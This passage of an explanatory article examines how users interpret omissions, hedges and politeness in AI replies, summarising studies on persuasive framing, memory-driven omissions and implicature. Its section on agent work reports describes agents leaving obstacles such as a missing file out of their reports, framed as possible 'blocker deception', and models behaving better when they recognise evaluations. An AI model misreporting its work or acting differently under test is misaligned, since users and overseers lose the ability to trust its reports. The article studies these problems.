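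The inference probably survives in ordinary life because people are much more likely to mention a requirement than to mention that there isn't one. Nobody expects a travel agent to list every permit a customer doesn't need. So the third reply is logically possible but rare in conversation, and silence again suggests that there is nothing to mention. Tsvilodub and colleagues used language models to propose the alternatives in place of a handwritten list. The proposals were generally suitable, but the models were less reliable at evaluating alternatives by theoretical measures. For now, 0.75 and 0.94 only illustrate the reasoning and are not estimates of what Caldass actually believed.

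### Misleading with true statements

ChatGPT had no apparent reason to keep the couple off their flight, but people sometimes leave things out in order to mislead. Using true statements to give a false impression is called *paltering*. Suppose a prospective tenant asks whether a flat is quiet, and the landlord replies that the neighbours upstairs are retired, knowing that a nightclub is about to open downstairs. The tenant takes this as a relevant answer and concludes that the flat is quiet, as the landlord intended. The tenant reasons just as Caldass did, but deliberate paltering is deception rather than a pragmatic misreading.

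A company that deploys a model can give it a similar motive. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tests whether a model summarises the same facts differently when it is given an institution's goal. It uses 160 invented scenarios in eight fields, including finance, healthcare and education. Each scenario describes a person facing a decision and gives six facts, three that favour what the institution wants and three that weigh against it. The same model summarises the facts twice, under two sets of instructions, neither of which tells it to mislead anyone. One set asks for a concise summary to support the decision. The other gives the model a role at the institution and states the institution's goal for the summary, such as more enrolments.

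Giannouris and colleagues compared the two summaries on five measures. A positive score means that the goal pushed the summary in the institution's favour or, on the specificity measure, made the model drop more of the numbers.

| Measure | What moves | Range across 12 model configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Coverage of favourable facts relative to adverse ones | −0.004 to 0.031 |
| Emphasis | Share of the text given to favourable facts | −0.028 to 0.146 |
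| Ordering | How often favourable facts come first | 0.035 to 0.171 |
| Specificity | Loss of numbers from the original facts | −0.005 to 0.039 |
| Framing | Wording that favours the goal | 0.146 to 0.305 |

The goals hardly changed which facts the models included. Even the largest selection score, from the small model Llama 3.1 8B, amounts to a net shift of one fact in about eleven scenarios. Framing changed most, and it shifted in the institution's favour for every model. For instance, a maximum cost of $8,900 might become "just $8,900". The highest framing score, from DeepSeek v4 with its reasoning mode on, is equivalent to changing the wording of about three in ten facts from neutral to favourable. The same model put the favourable fact first in about 17 more of every 100 pairs. Reasoning before answering increased DeepSeek's average distortion but slightly reduced Qwen3 32B's.

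The selection scores give some reassurance that a reader looking for risks in these summaries would nearly always find as many as in the neutral version. But the score only compares favourable facts with adverse ones, so a summary that dropped one benefit and one risk would score the same as one that dropped nothing. The models were also given all six facts, already picked out as relevant, whereas ChatGPT had to bring up the ESTA unprompted. And nobody made a decision after reading the summaries, so the scores measure changes in the text but not how far those changes would mislead readers.

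Preference training, which uses people's ratings of replies, could encourage paltering even if no company asks for it. A rater who doesn't know about the nightclub has no reason to mark down a pleasant answer about the neighbours, and may well prefer it to one full of warnings. Raters who know the missing fact, or who judge the answer by how the user's decision turned out, would discourage paltering.

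### When the user has asked for short answers

A model can also leave out important facts because it is following the user's preferences. Many assistants now save notes about their users and apply them in later conversations. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, tested what happens when one of those notes concerns the length or difficulty of answers.

The test has 100 everyday scenarios across 25 areas of life. In one, the assistant has a note that the user has an attached garage, and the user asks where to set up a generator out of the rain. A useful answer has to mention carbon monoxide, even though the user doesn't bring it up. Every scenario has two or three critical items like this, which would change the decision or protect the user. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the scenarios, a second model checked them, and Cahyono reviewed them. Five other models then answered the questions with different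 notes in memory, and two further models graded the answers without being shown which notes the answering model had.

Cahyono counted an item as missing only if both graders found it absent, so even a vague mention kept an item from being counted. An omission counted as silent only if neither grader saw any sign in the answer that something was missing.

The simplest comparison adds a single line to the notes: "Prefers short, simple answers".

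| Model | Answers missing a critical item, no preference saved | With the stated preference saved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% |

Every model left out more. Depending on the model, 78% to 96% of the answers that dropped a critical item contained no hint of the omission.

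One misreading can lead to another. A user who says she likes short answers, perhaps after a long reply about a dinner menu, is most likely asking for fewer words, but the model treats this as willingness to go without a safety warning. Later she asks about a generator and gets a short answer with no warning. She may have forgotten her earlier remark by then, and she concludes that there is nothing to warn her about.

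A short answer can still include the warning. Even Gemini, the model with the worst overall record, did so at least some of the time. With the same preference saved, it answered the generator question in 23 words, including the warning about keeping the generator at a distance.

The missing rates also give a rough value for q, the chance that an answerer stays silent when there is something to say. Suppose a user thinks it equally likely that there is or isn't something important she hasn't asked about. With no preference saved, a Gemini answer that raises nothing should make her at least 86% sure that there is nothing. With the brevity preference saved, the figure falls to between 60% and 70%. This estimate treats an answer that misses one of several items as if it had missed them all, so it probably understates how strongly silence suggests that there is nothing to raise. Still, the drop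 is large, and nothing in the answer itself shows her that it has happened.

Cahyono also looked at preferences the models inferred. In an unrelated chat, such as one about organising a garage, the user mentioned getting anxious and being hopeless with numbers and forms. The models wrote this into their own notes in 78% to 100% of cases. GPT-6 Luna recorded it as general advice to use gentle language and avoid making tasks feel overwhelming. Answers on other topics then missed critical items more often, by 14 percentage points for Gemini, 7 for DeepSeek and GLM, and 5 for Haiku. Luna's 3-point increase could have been chance. Between 75% and 94% of these omissions were silent.

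This evidence is weaker than the evidence on stated preferences because part of the increase came simply from having had an earlier chat. When Cahyono compared these answers with answers given after the same chat without the remark, only DeepSeek showed a clear effect, of 8 points.

When the notes described the user as anxious and bad with numbers but recorded no request for brevity, three of the models still left out more than they did with irrelevant notes of the same length, by 7 to 12 points. However, they often told the user that they had left something out. A request for short answers may lead models to drop the sentence that would have admitted the gap. If so, users who ask for brevity lose a warning that would have given them a reason to ask for the missing information.

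Some answers left out the case for the option they didn't recommend. In twenty of the scenarios, the best choice depended on what the user values, such as when choosing between two kinds of life insurance. With no preference saved, the models picked an option without explaining the trade-off in only 0% to 3% of answers. With the stated preference for short answers, Gemini did this in 38% of answers, DeepSeek in 33%, Haiku in 15%, GLM in 10% and Luna in 3%. When a parent asked whether to fly or take the train to Edinburgh with two young children, Gemini recommended the train because of its carbon footprint and because it is usually easier with children. The parent could reasonably conclude that flying had no advantage worth mentioning.

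These figures are counts of what the answers left out. No users took part, so it is unknown how many people would have drawn the false conclusion. The graders disagreed on 18% of the critical items, and the list of what counted as critical came mostly from a model. The most striking numbers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, an old and lightweight model. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because all five models moved the same way when the only change was one line of memory.

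Together with JANUS, these results suggest that a motive to mislead is not the main concern when models omit facts. In JANUS, models serving an institution's goal changed the wording but kept nearly the same balance of facts, whereas the models here dropped facts while following a preference that looked harmless. The two tests differ too much for a direct comparison, though, mainly because the JANUS models had a short list to work from.

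### Silence in an agent's work report

Users also have to interpret omissions when they hand over a whole task. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running programs, and then reports what it did. Suppose a user asks an agent to update a budget from three departments' spreadsheets. One spreadsheet is missing, so the agent keeps last year's figures for that department. It then reports that it has updated the budget and that the totals add up, without mentioning the missing file. Both statements are true, and the user sends the budget to her manager.

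Her conclusion that nothing went wrong is better founded than Caldass's. Caldass had to guess that ChatGPT would think of other permits, but the agent encountered the problem itself when it tried to open the file and failed. A work report is meant to tell the user what she needs to know before relying on the work, so by the maxim of Quantity it should mention the missing spreadsheet.

A model misleads users when it leaves out an obstacle that affected the finished work, or one that would change what the user does next. Other obstacles can go unmentioned. If a download fails and works on the second attempt, most users would rather not hear about it, and a report that listed every such problem would make the important ones harder to find.

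In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* described this problem in two new models. In two tests, the models failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend, and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

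So a model can get better at doing a task properly while getting worse at reporting where it fell short. This is awkward for users because, as agents make fewer visible mistakes, people have less reason to check the work themselves and depend more on the report. Inaccurate statements in coding agents' reports are a related problem, but a user can at least check a statement. In the case of the missing spreadsheet, the user would have to think to ask whether all three files were there.

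Whether a user in this position has misread the agent depends on why the agent didn't mention the obstacle. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the models, has a page headed "Blocker Deception", where a blocker is something that stops work from continuing. If the agent left the problem out so that the user would think the task was complete, "deception" is the right word. If it had no such aim and only listed what it had done, the user misread the report. A follow-up question offers some evidence, though a user who believes the work is finished has no particular reason to ask one. An agent that answers "Did anything go wrong?" by describing the missing file at once was probably not hiding it, whereas one that denies any problem has lied.

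Test results may also be a poor guide to what agents do in ordinary work. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor did, and expects evaluations to become more misleading over time. A model that recognises a test might report obstacles more carefully during the test than in ordinary work. If that happens, the rates OpenAI measured are too low.

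## What do users take hedges, confidence and politeness to mean?

A model can mention a problem and still leave the user with the wrong idea of how likely or serious it is. The user's impression depends largely on the model's hedges, the words and phrases that weaken a claim, such as "possibly" or "in most cases". If a doctor tells a patient, "You will possibly go deaf soon," he may not know whether it will happen, or he may be fairly sure it will and have added "possibly" to soften the news. The patient will probably plan differently depending on which she thinks he means.

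People often use words like "possibly" out of tact. *Tactful or Doubtful?* (Bonnefon and Villejoubert, 2006) cites a count in which 39% of American English speakers' probability expressions served to protect face rather than convey a likelihood. For example, a speaker who tells someone that his bad breath is "possibly" why people avoid him may be softening the criticism rather than expressing doubt. An earlier study by the same researchers, *Communicating Likelihood and Managing Face* (2005), found that "possibly" and "probably" conveyed higher probabilities when they accompanied a criticism or an imposition than when they accompanied something harmless.

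### The severity bias

Listeners also take a probability word to mean a higher probability when it describes a more serious medical condition. Psychologists call this the severity bias. They first attributed it to worry, which might draw people's attention to the higher probabilities a word could cover. Bonnefon and Villejoubert proposed instead that when the news is bad, people more often think the speaker chose the word out of tact.

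Researchers asked 810 adults in France to imagine their family doctor saying they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and saying the same about deafness. The two conditions were about equally common in France. For each condition, participants rated how well every probability from 10% to 100% matched what the doctor thought, and the researchers recorded the best match. Participants then said whether they thought the doctor had used "possibly" because he was unsure or to break the news tactfully.

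| | Insomnia | Deafness |
|---|---|---|
| Share who thought the doctor was being tactful | 17.4% | 60% |
| Best-matching probability, among those who heard tact | 71% | 74% |
| Best-matching probability, among those who heard doubt | 57% | 55% |
| Best-matching probability, everyone | 59% | 67% |

People who understood the word the same way gave nearly the same number for both conditions. The overall difference of eight points therefore comes almost entirely from how many people took the word as tact. If only 17.4% had done so for deafness, as they did for insomnia, the average for deafness would have been about 58%. The 295 participants who thought the doctor was unsure both times showed no bias, with averages of 57% for insomnia and 56% for deafness.

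Participants gave their numbers before they explained the word, so some may have chosen "tactful" to justify a high number. The researchers also left out 131 people who thought insomnia was the worse news, and the remaining answers varied a lot between participants. The doctor was imaginary, so nobody can say which participants understood him correctly. With a real doctor, a patient who mistakes honest uncertainty for tact will overestimate the risk, and one who makes the opposite mistake will underestimate it.

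Giving an exact figure may not prevent this misunderstanding. According to *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory*, later experiments found that listeners who assumed the speaker was being polite or cautious raised both numerical and verbal estimates of bad outcomes, because they thought the speaker was playing down the risk. This suggests that the misunderstanding is pragmatic and not just a disagreement about what "possibly" means.

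*The risk of polite misunderstandings*, a review by Bonnefon, Aidan Feeney and Wim De Neys, examines politeness in high-stakes situations, such as flying a plane in an emergency or choosing a medical treatment. They argue that politeness takes mental effort to interpret and leaves people confused about what the speaker really means. Feeney pointed out in the National Post's *Wellbeing* that people tend to be more polite in more serious situations, which is when confusion does the most damage. The review also calls for research on the nonverbal cues that help people interpret polite remarks. Cues such as a pause or a lowered voice are missing from a model's typed replies.

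Nobody appears to have repeated the deafness experiment with an AI as the doctor. Rao and colleagues' irony experiment did not settle whether people expect less politeness from an AI. If they do, they should show less severity bias, but they would also be more likely to underestimate a risk when a model has learned to soften bad news.

### What number does "likely" stand for?

A user who correctly reads a hedge as a probability may still attach the wrong number to it. Kejriwal (2026), in *‘Probably’ doesn’t mean the same thing to your AI*, gives the example of a model that uses "likely" for an 80% chance while a human reader takes it to mean about 65%.

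*An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, preprint, 2024) compared the numbers that several models and 123 people gave for 17 expressions of probability. The models saw each expression in short passages. GPT-4's numbers differed reliably from people's for 12 of the expressions and GPT-3.5's for 11, so the more capable model was, if anything, slightly further from people. For GPT-4, the typical difference was 15 percentage points for "likely" and 10 for "probable", "unlikely" and "little chance". There was no reliable difference for "almost certain", "highly likely" or "about even".

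Kejriwal also writes that changing "he" to "she" in a prompt often made the models' estimates more rigid, but the preprint gives little evidence of a difference between the two. The models' estimates varied less than people's whenever the prompt mentioned a man or a woman, but each model gave almost the same numbers for the male and female versions.

The language of the prompt made little difference for most expressions but a large difference for a few. Switching from English to Chinese moved "highly likely" by 10 points for both GPT models, but it moved "we doubt" by 40 points for GPT-4 and 65 for GPT-3.5. This may be a translation problem, since the usual Chinese verb for "doubt", *huáiyí*, can also mean "suspect". "We doubt that it will rain" could then be read as "we suspect that it will rain", which means nearly the opposite.

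Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, found a similar pattern in 19 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked each model what probability each of eleven expressions stood for, without any context, and compared the answers with averages from 20 earlier studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people did and gave matching probabilities for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but tended to give higher ones for the rest. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people. People also disagree more about "possible" than about most such words, with some placing it near zero and others near 50%.

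The stronger models at least used words consistently. Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, asked for a word to describe it, and separately asked what number that word stood for. On average, GPT-5.5's second number was 4.5 points away from the original, and Claude Opus 4.5's was 6.6 points away. The small Llama 3 8B was off by 28 points, more than if it had answered 50 every time. A model can therefore use words fairly consistently and still mean different numbers by them than its reader does.

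Suppose a user planning a garden party asks a model whether it will rain. The model has a forecast that puts the chance at 51%, and it tells her that rain is possible. Hiring a marquee costs £400, and rain without one would cost her £1,000, so the marquee is worth hiring if the chance of rain is above 40%. She takes "possible" to mean 37% and doesn't hire one. At 51%, going without costs her £510 on average, which is £110 more than the marquee. The mistake comes mainly from the word "possible", so an exact figure would probably have prevented it, unlike in the doctor example.

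The example assumes that a model chooses words on the same scale it uses to interpret them. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested how models choose them. They gave nine models sets of 100 simulated risk estimates, on subjects from floods to restaurant recommendations, and had them pick one of seven phrases for how likely the event was. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 for using stronger phrases for higher probabilities, and its choices were on average only 8 points from the middle of the ranges that experts assign to those phrases. All nine models tended to overstate the likelihood, GPT-5.4 by only about one point.

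When nine models had to choose a phrase to express a probability, most chose phrases that would lead readers to overestimate the chance. Petridis and colleagues would predict the opposite, because readers should underestimate the chance if a model reserves "likely" for higher probabilities than people do. Most of the nine were small, older models, so the result may not hold more widely, but it is a good reason not to apply a standard correction to every hedge a model writes.

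The same experiment asked models for a second phrase describing how certain the prediction was. A 30% chance of a flood can be a firm estimate based on many records or a rough guess from a few, and someone deciding whether to wait for more data needs to know which. No model scored above 0.40 on this, including GPT-5.4, and they nearly always picked a moderate phrase such as "somewhat certain". A different scoring method raised GPT-5.4 from 0.37 to 0.57. The test was also a little unfair, because the scoring penalised models that left phrases unused, even though "completely uncertain" never fit. Even the vaguest predictions were fairly precise, with an estimate near 50% typically varying by only about 7 points either way. Still, a user who is told "somewhat certain" every time can't distinguish firm estimates from rough ones.

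### How sure does the model sound?

Many answers contain no hedge, and users draw conclusions from that too. By Grice's maxim of Quality, a plain statement suggests the speaker is confident.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared users' confidence in a model's answers with the model's own. A model's confidence here is the probability it assigns internally to its answer being right, which users normally don't see. The researchers measured two differences:

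- **The calibration gap** is the difference between how closely the model's confidence matches its accuracy and how closely users' confidence does. If a user is 90% sure of each of 20 answers and 12 turn out to be right, she is overconfident by 30 points.
- **The discrimination gap** is the difference in how well the model and its users tell right answers from wrong ones. The measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1.

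For the first, the researchers sorted answers into bands by confidence and calculated

error = Σ (n_b / N) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in band b and N is the total. The calibration gap is the users' error compared with the model's.

Across two experiments, 301 people in the United States each judged 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o. They saw the question and the model's explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. With the models' normal explanations, people generally overestimated the answers' accuracy. Their scores for telling right answers from wrong ones were between 0.59 and 0.60, not far above guessing, while the models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78. When *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study, Steyvers described this gap to UC Irvine (2025) as a disconnect between what models know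 and what people think they know.

The second experiment varied the wording and length of the explanations. People were most confident in an answer when the model said it was sure, less confident when it began "I am somewhat sure", and least confident when it began "I am not sure". They also trusted longer explanations more, much as a chattier style raised trust in Liao and Sundar's experiment. But the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a statement of confidence.

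Steyvers and colleagues think people were relying on length as a superficial cue. Length can be a reasonable cue with a human speaker, since someone who can say a lot about an answer often knows the subject. But a language model can write a fluent paragraph for a wrong answer about as easily as for a right one.

The researchers then looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, and both gaps narrowed. However, participants did no better than before when they had to answer the questions themselves. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know the right one. Outside an experiment, a user with that doubt could at least look the answer up.

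The calibration gap may be smaller today because models are more accurate. Steyvers and colleagues chose many questions that were hard for the models, which got only about 50% to 63% right. Someone who trusts every answer from a current model will be right more often than that on similar questions. But better accuracy doesn't by itself help users spot the answers that are still wrong, so the discrimination gap could persist.

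### Newer tests of users' confidence

No direct replication with 2026 models appears to exist. The nearest study is *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), which used DeepSeek R1's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems. Each of 125 high school graduates judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a small bonus for each correct judgment. The acceptance rates for wrong answers below are calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

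| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 61% | 53% |
| The answer and a case for it | 75% | 58% |
| The answer and the model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| The answer and cases for and against it | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that explanations make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Showing the full reasoning mostly increased acceptance of right answers, and with only 25 people in each group, the small rises for wrong answers could be chance. It is clearer that people accepted about half of the wrong answers under every condition, even with money at stake.

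Two other 2026 studies also found that extra information did little to improve users' judgment. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants got 37.0% of a set of tasks right alone, 49.8% after seeing an AI's prediction, and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation, although the explanation made them more confident. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people agreed with a model's wrong answers 52% to 57% of the time, whether or not the interface showed how uncertain the model was. These findings make Steyvers and colleagues' result look less general, since telling users about uncertainty can help them but apparently not in every form.

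It also helps only if the model's confidence is accurate. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were overconfident on average, particularly on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. Asking a model whether it is sure may not be a good check either. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that every model tested was more confident in an answer when it appeared as the model's own than when it appeared as the user's. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, collected people's ratings of hedges and found that most models' hedges were a poor guide to whether their answers were right, but that careful prompting made the hedges considerably more reliable.

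### Polite feedback on a user's work

People also soften their opinions with polite wording. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Perils of Polite Misunderstandings* gives the example of a friend who asks for an opinion on his questionable new haircut and is told it's "really unique". If he takes this as a compliment, the misunderstanding does little harm. Such politeness is riskier when someone wants advice on how to spend her savings.

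Suppose a user asks a model to review her plan for a café. Rent and wages will use up her money in the fourth month, long before she expects to make a profit. The model replies that the plan is well organised and shows a real understanding of her customers. It adds that the cash-flow assumptions could use another look. She is pleased and signs the lease.

The model did criticise the plan, but she understandably discounted the criticism. People normally expect a reviewer who has spotted a fatal flaw to start with it, so the opening praise sounds like the verdict. "Could use another look" then sounds like a suggestion for improving a plan that already works. A user with more experience of tactful reviewers might take the praise as a preamble and focus on the comment about cash flow. As with "possibly", the soft wording can mean a small problem or a large one described kindly.

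Cognitive scientists have extended the Rational Speech Act framework to polite speech by giving the speaker a second goal, which is to make the listener feel good. One simple version is

P(u | m) ∝ exp(α [φ log P(m | u) + (1 − φ) V(u)])

where V(u) is how pleasant the words are to hear and φ is how much the speaker cares about being informative rather than kind. P(m | u) on the right is again the literal listener's probability.

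Suppose α is 2 and the problem is equally likely to be minor or serious. The reviewer can say that the cash flow "could use another look" or that it "doesn't add up". Taken literally, the first phrase implies a 20% chance that the problem is serious, and the second a 90% chance. The first is also nicer to hear, with a V of 2 compared with 0. A reviewer who cares only about informing (φ = 1) would use the softer phrase for a serious problem about 5% of the time, while one who cares equally about both goals (φ = 0.5) would do so about 62% of the time. A user who hears the softer phrase should therefore infer a 5% chance of a serious problem if φ is 1, but a 39% chance if φ is 0.5.

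The café owner assumed the model was blunter than it was. With a different model, she could easily make the opposite mistake and abandon a good plan over a minor comment. She can't easily tell how polite a model is being, and its politeness may change without her noticing. In Cahyono's tests, for example, GPT-6 Luna saved a note to use gentle language. A user who doesn't know about such a note has no reason to start taking mild criticism more seriously.

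No study seems to have shown people real feedback from models and asked how serious they thought the problems were, so we don't know how often users discount a model's criticism. In the JANUS summaries, an institution's goal changed the wording much more than the balance of facts. A reader of those summaries would have much the same difficulty as the café owner, although that test was about persuasion rather than sparing anyone's feelings.

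This is different from *sycophancy*, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. If the model had praised the plan without mentioning the cash flow, or had called the assumptions sound, the user would have understood the reply correctly, but it would have lacked the criticism she needed. If a model praises every plan, its praise is no evidence that her plan is good, however carefully she reads it.

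One way to tell a misread warning from a missing one is to show the reply to an accountant who has not seen the plan. If the reply says that the money runs out in the fourth month but calls this "something to keep an eye on", the accountant will see that the business is in trouble, and a user who doesn't has misread a polite warning. If the reply never mentions money, the accountant can't see the problem either. A reply saying that the cash flow "could use another look" falls in between. It identifies the right part of the plan without saying how bad the problem is, and an evaluator who checked only whether the model had mentioned cash flow would give it full marks.

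## How well do models grasp what users mean but do not say?

Users hint, soften things and leave out what seems obvious, so a model has to work out what they mean, including how serious a politely worded problem is. Researchers began testing this in earnest around 2022. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the early tests found that larger models understood implied meanings better than smaller ones and that some kinds of further training helped. Overall, models scored well below people.

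### Written dialogues and real conversations

Newer models still do much worse on some implicatures than on others. In *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026) gave models up to GPT-5.4 a total of 271 short passages, each of which implied something without stating it, and asked whether the implied statement was true.

| Kind of passage | People | Best model |
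|---|---|---|
| "Some" implying "not all" | 100% | 100% (Gemma 3 27B) |
| Implied causes in newspaper articles | 90% | 94% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Two-line dialogues written for research | 91% | 81% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) |
| Real telephone conversations | 78% | 60% (Llama 3.3 70B) |

The perfect score for "some" is weak evidence that models understand what the word implies, because two of them gave the right answer every time even when the researchers removed the sentence containing it. One of the implied statements, for example, was that not all places tax people heavily, which a model could easily guess without that sentence.

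On the telephone conversations, every model except Llama 3.3 scored below 50%. The correct answer was always "true", so these models must usually have answered "false". This suggests that they were reluctant to draw the implied conclusion rather than guessing at random. In one conversation, a speaker mentions living close to a golf course, and the implied statement is that the family plays golf near home, which a careful reader might well hesitate to conclude.

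The study also scored people and models by different standards. People rated how likely each statement was on a seven-point scale, and Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues counted any rating above a person's own average as recognising the implicature. A model had to give "true" a higher probability than "false". Someone who thought the golf statement was only fairly likely could therefore pass, while an equally uncertain model could fail. The 18-point gap is probably partly real, but its size is uncertain.

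The same study tested whether models revise their interpretation when a speaker cancels an implicature. In one example, Bo asks Aya whether there is anything to help with, and Aya replies that Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks. Bo can infer that Cai needs help. Aya then adds that Cai must have got round to it by now, which makes that less likely. In the telephone conversations, people drew the first conclusion and then weakened it in 72% of cases, compared with 40% for the best model, Qwen3 32B Thinking.

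GPT-5.4 kept its original judgment after an irrelevant remark 96% of the time, but it moved in the right direction only 32% of the time after a remark that should have strengthened or weakened the conclusion. The 32% may be low partly because the researchers estimated GPT-5.4's confidence by asking it ten times. If it had already answered "true" all ten times, its measured confidence couldn't rise.

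Models can also be more literal than people about numbers. *CogGym* (2026), a project that compares people and models on psychology experiments, includes a story in which Fred buys a laptop, a friend asks if it was expensive, and Fred says, "It cost $51." People gave a price of exactly $51 a probability of about 19% and spread the rest over $50 and several prices between $500 and $1,001. Google's Gemini gave $51 a probability of 100% every time, and GPT-5.2 gave it about 80% on average. The people weren't necessarily right, since Fred may have found a bargain, but a model that accepts an implausible number without question will sometimes base a whole answer on a user's slip or joke.

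### One question in many situations

Earlier studies mostly found that models were too literal. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) shows that models also read too much into a remark. The test keeps the wording of a question fixed and changes the situation. "Have you done your homework?" is a scolding when a father says it sternly to a daughter who is playing a game. When a panicked student asks her classmates, it conveys that she hasn't finished her own. A teaching assistant who has just noticed that the wrong assignment went out might ask it with regret, hoping nobody has started.

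Arai and Ren selected 30 everyday questions by hand and had GPT-4o expand them to 300. They then gave GPT-4o a question and one of 23 intentions, such as scolding, promising or apologising, and asked it to invent a situation in which someone would ask the question with that intention. GPT-4o could decline if the combination made no sense, since it is hard, for example, to make a promise by asking about homework.

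Each test item has five interpretations of a question. One fits the situation, one is what the question would mean without context, and three fit other situations. All five are reasonable readings of the same words, so a model has to use the situation to choose between them.

Sixty-two people checked the items, and Arai and Ren kept 819 on which at least four out of five readers agreed. They tested twelve models on 400 of the more difficult ones. GPT-5 Nano scored lowest, at 45%, and OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 67%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 65% and GPT-5 reached 62%, while people averaged 88%. (The paper's introduction gives a best score of 76% for GPT-4o, but its results table puts that model at 62%.)

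The gap between models and people is probably smaller in ordinary conversation, because Arai and Ren picked many of the 400 items on the grounds that the two had disagreed about them. GPT-4o scored about 82% on the full set. The selection also keeps the human score high. If at least four out of five readers agree on every item, the readers' average agreement with the majority can't fall below 80%.

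The models' mistakes are more informative than their scores. In one item, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one, who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as a kind offer, but a model chose the interpretation "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." Arai and Ren think the model put too much weight on the word "confidently", whereas people don't usually assume hostility without a clear sign of it.

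In another item, a parent refuses a child's request for louder music and later asks with a sheepish expression, "Could you please turn down the volume?" People took this as a request for quieter music and thought the parent was sheepish about having to ask again. The model interpreted it as an apology for not considering the child's love of music. That reading fits the situation, but it needs an extra assumption about what the parent regrets.

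Models tended not to infer that someone near a golf course plays golf, yet they readily read an apology into a request about the volume. Training them to infer more from what people write would therefore fix some mistakes and make others worse. They would need to judge more accurately how much to infer from each situation.

### When people disagree about the answer

All of these tests assume that each remark has one correct interpretation, but people often disagree. Kang (2026), in *Understanding Conversational Implicatures in Humans and LLMs*, analysed answers from 20 native English speakers who chose between two interpretations of each remark. They chose the intended one 92.1% of the time overall and 99.2% of the time for sarcasm, but only 79.2% of the time for roundabout descriptions of causes, such as "The intruders were the reason behind the passing of the victims."

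On the same 36 items, GPT-4o mini scored 86.1% and Gemini 1.5 Flash 80.6%. The test was too small to show a reliable difference between these models and people. Both models did worst on sentences such as "Carolyn had the ability to paint the board", which Kang wrote to imply that Carolyn did not paint it. Kang accepts that a reader could reasonably conclude only that she may or may not have painted it, but the test did not offer that option.

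In *Conversational Implicatures through the Lens of LLMs*, Lombardi and Lenci (2026) make the more general objection that implicatures are inherently ambiguous and people's interpretations of them vary widely. They argue that comparing models with a single "correct" answer therefore hides something important about human understanding.

A test based on the majority reading of a remark can give full marks to a model that misreads many users. Suppose 100 users respond to a draft with "I suppose that works". Sixty are accepting it, and forty are politely hoping for another version. A model that always took the remark as acceptance would pass the test but misread forty users. A model that asked users which they meant could avoid misreading anyone, but a multiple-choice test gives it no way to ask.

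Hota and Jokinen (2025), in *Implicature in Interaction*, measured how much readers disagree about messages to an AI assistant. They wrote 30 messages with three kinds of implied purpose:

- **Seeking information.** "Will it rain tomorrow?" suggests that the user is planning her day.
- **Seeking direction.** "I don't know how to start this assignment" is a request for help in the form of a statement.
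- **Expressing a feeling.** "I feel so relieved today" calls for some acknowledgement, and advice can wait.

Fifty-one people sorted the messages into these categories. On the median message, 72% chose the most popular category, and on the most disputed message, 43% did. Two people picked at random agreed 61% of the time.

GPT-4o matched the category readers chose most often on 26 of the 30 messages. GPT-4 matched it on 22, Mistral 7B on 16, Llama 2 on 15 and GPT-3.5 on 10, which is about what random guessing would achieve. These models are old, and a current one might match all 30, but more than a quarter of readers would still disagree with it on a typical message. The researchers wrote the messages, so the study can't show how often people or models would be right about what a real user wanted.

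### Do users prefer a model that knows what they meant?

Hota and Jokinen ran two further experiments to test whether a better grasp of intent improves replies. They had five models answer the 30 messages twice, once normally and once with a brief description of the kind of purpose behind each message. In the first experiment, 84 people each rated a sample of the replies from 1 to 5 without knowing which had been written with the description.

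The replies written with the description scored higher for both relevance and quality. Quality rose by 0.40 points for messages seeking direction and 0.33 for those expressing a feeling. For messages seeking information it rose by only 0.07, which could be chance. A small gain makes sense there, because a question about the weather, for example, gets much the same answer whatever the reason for asking.

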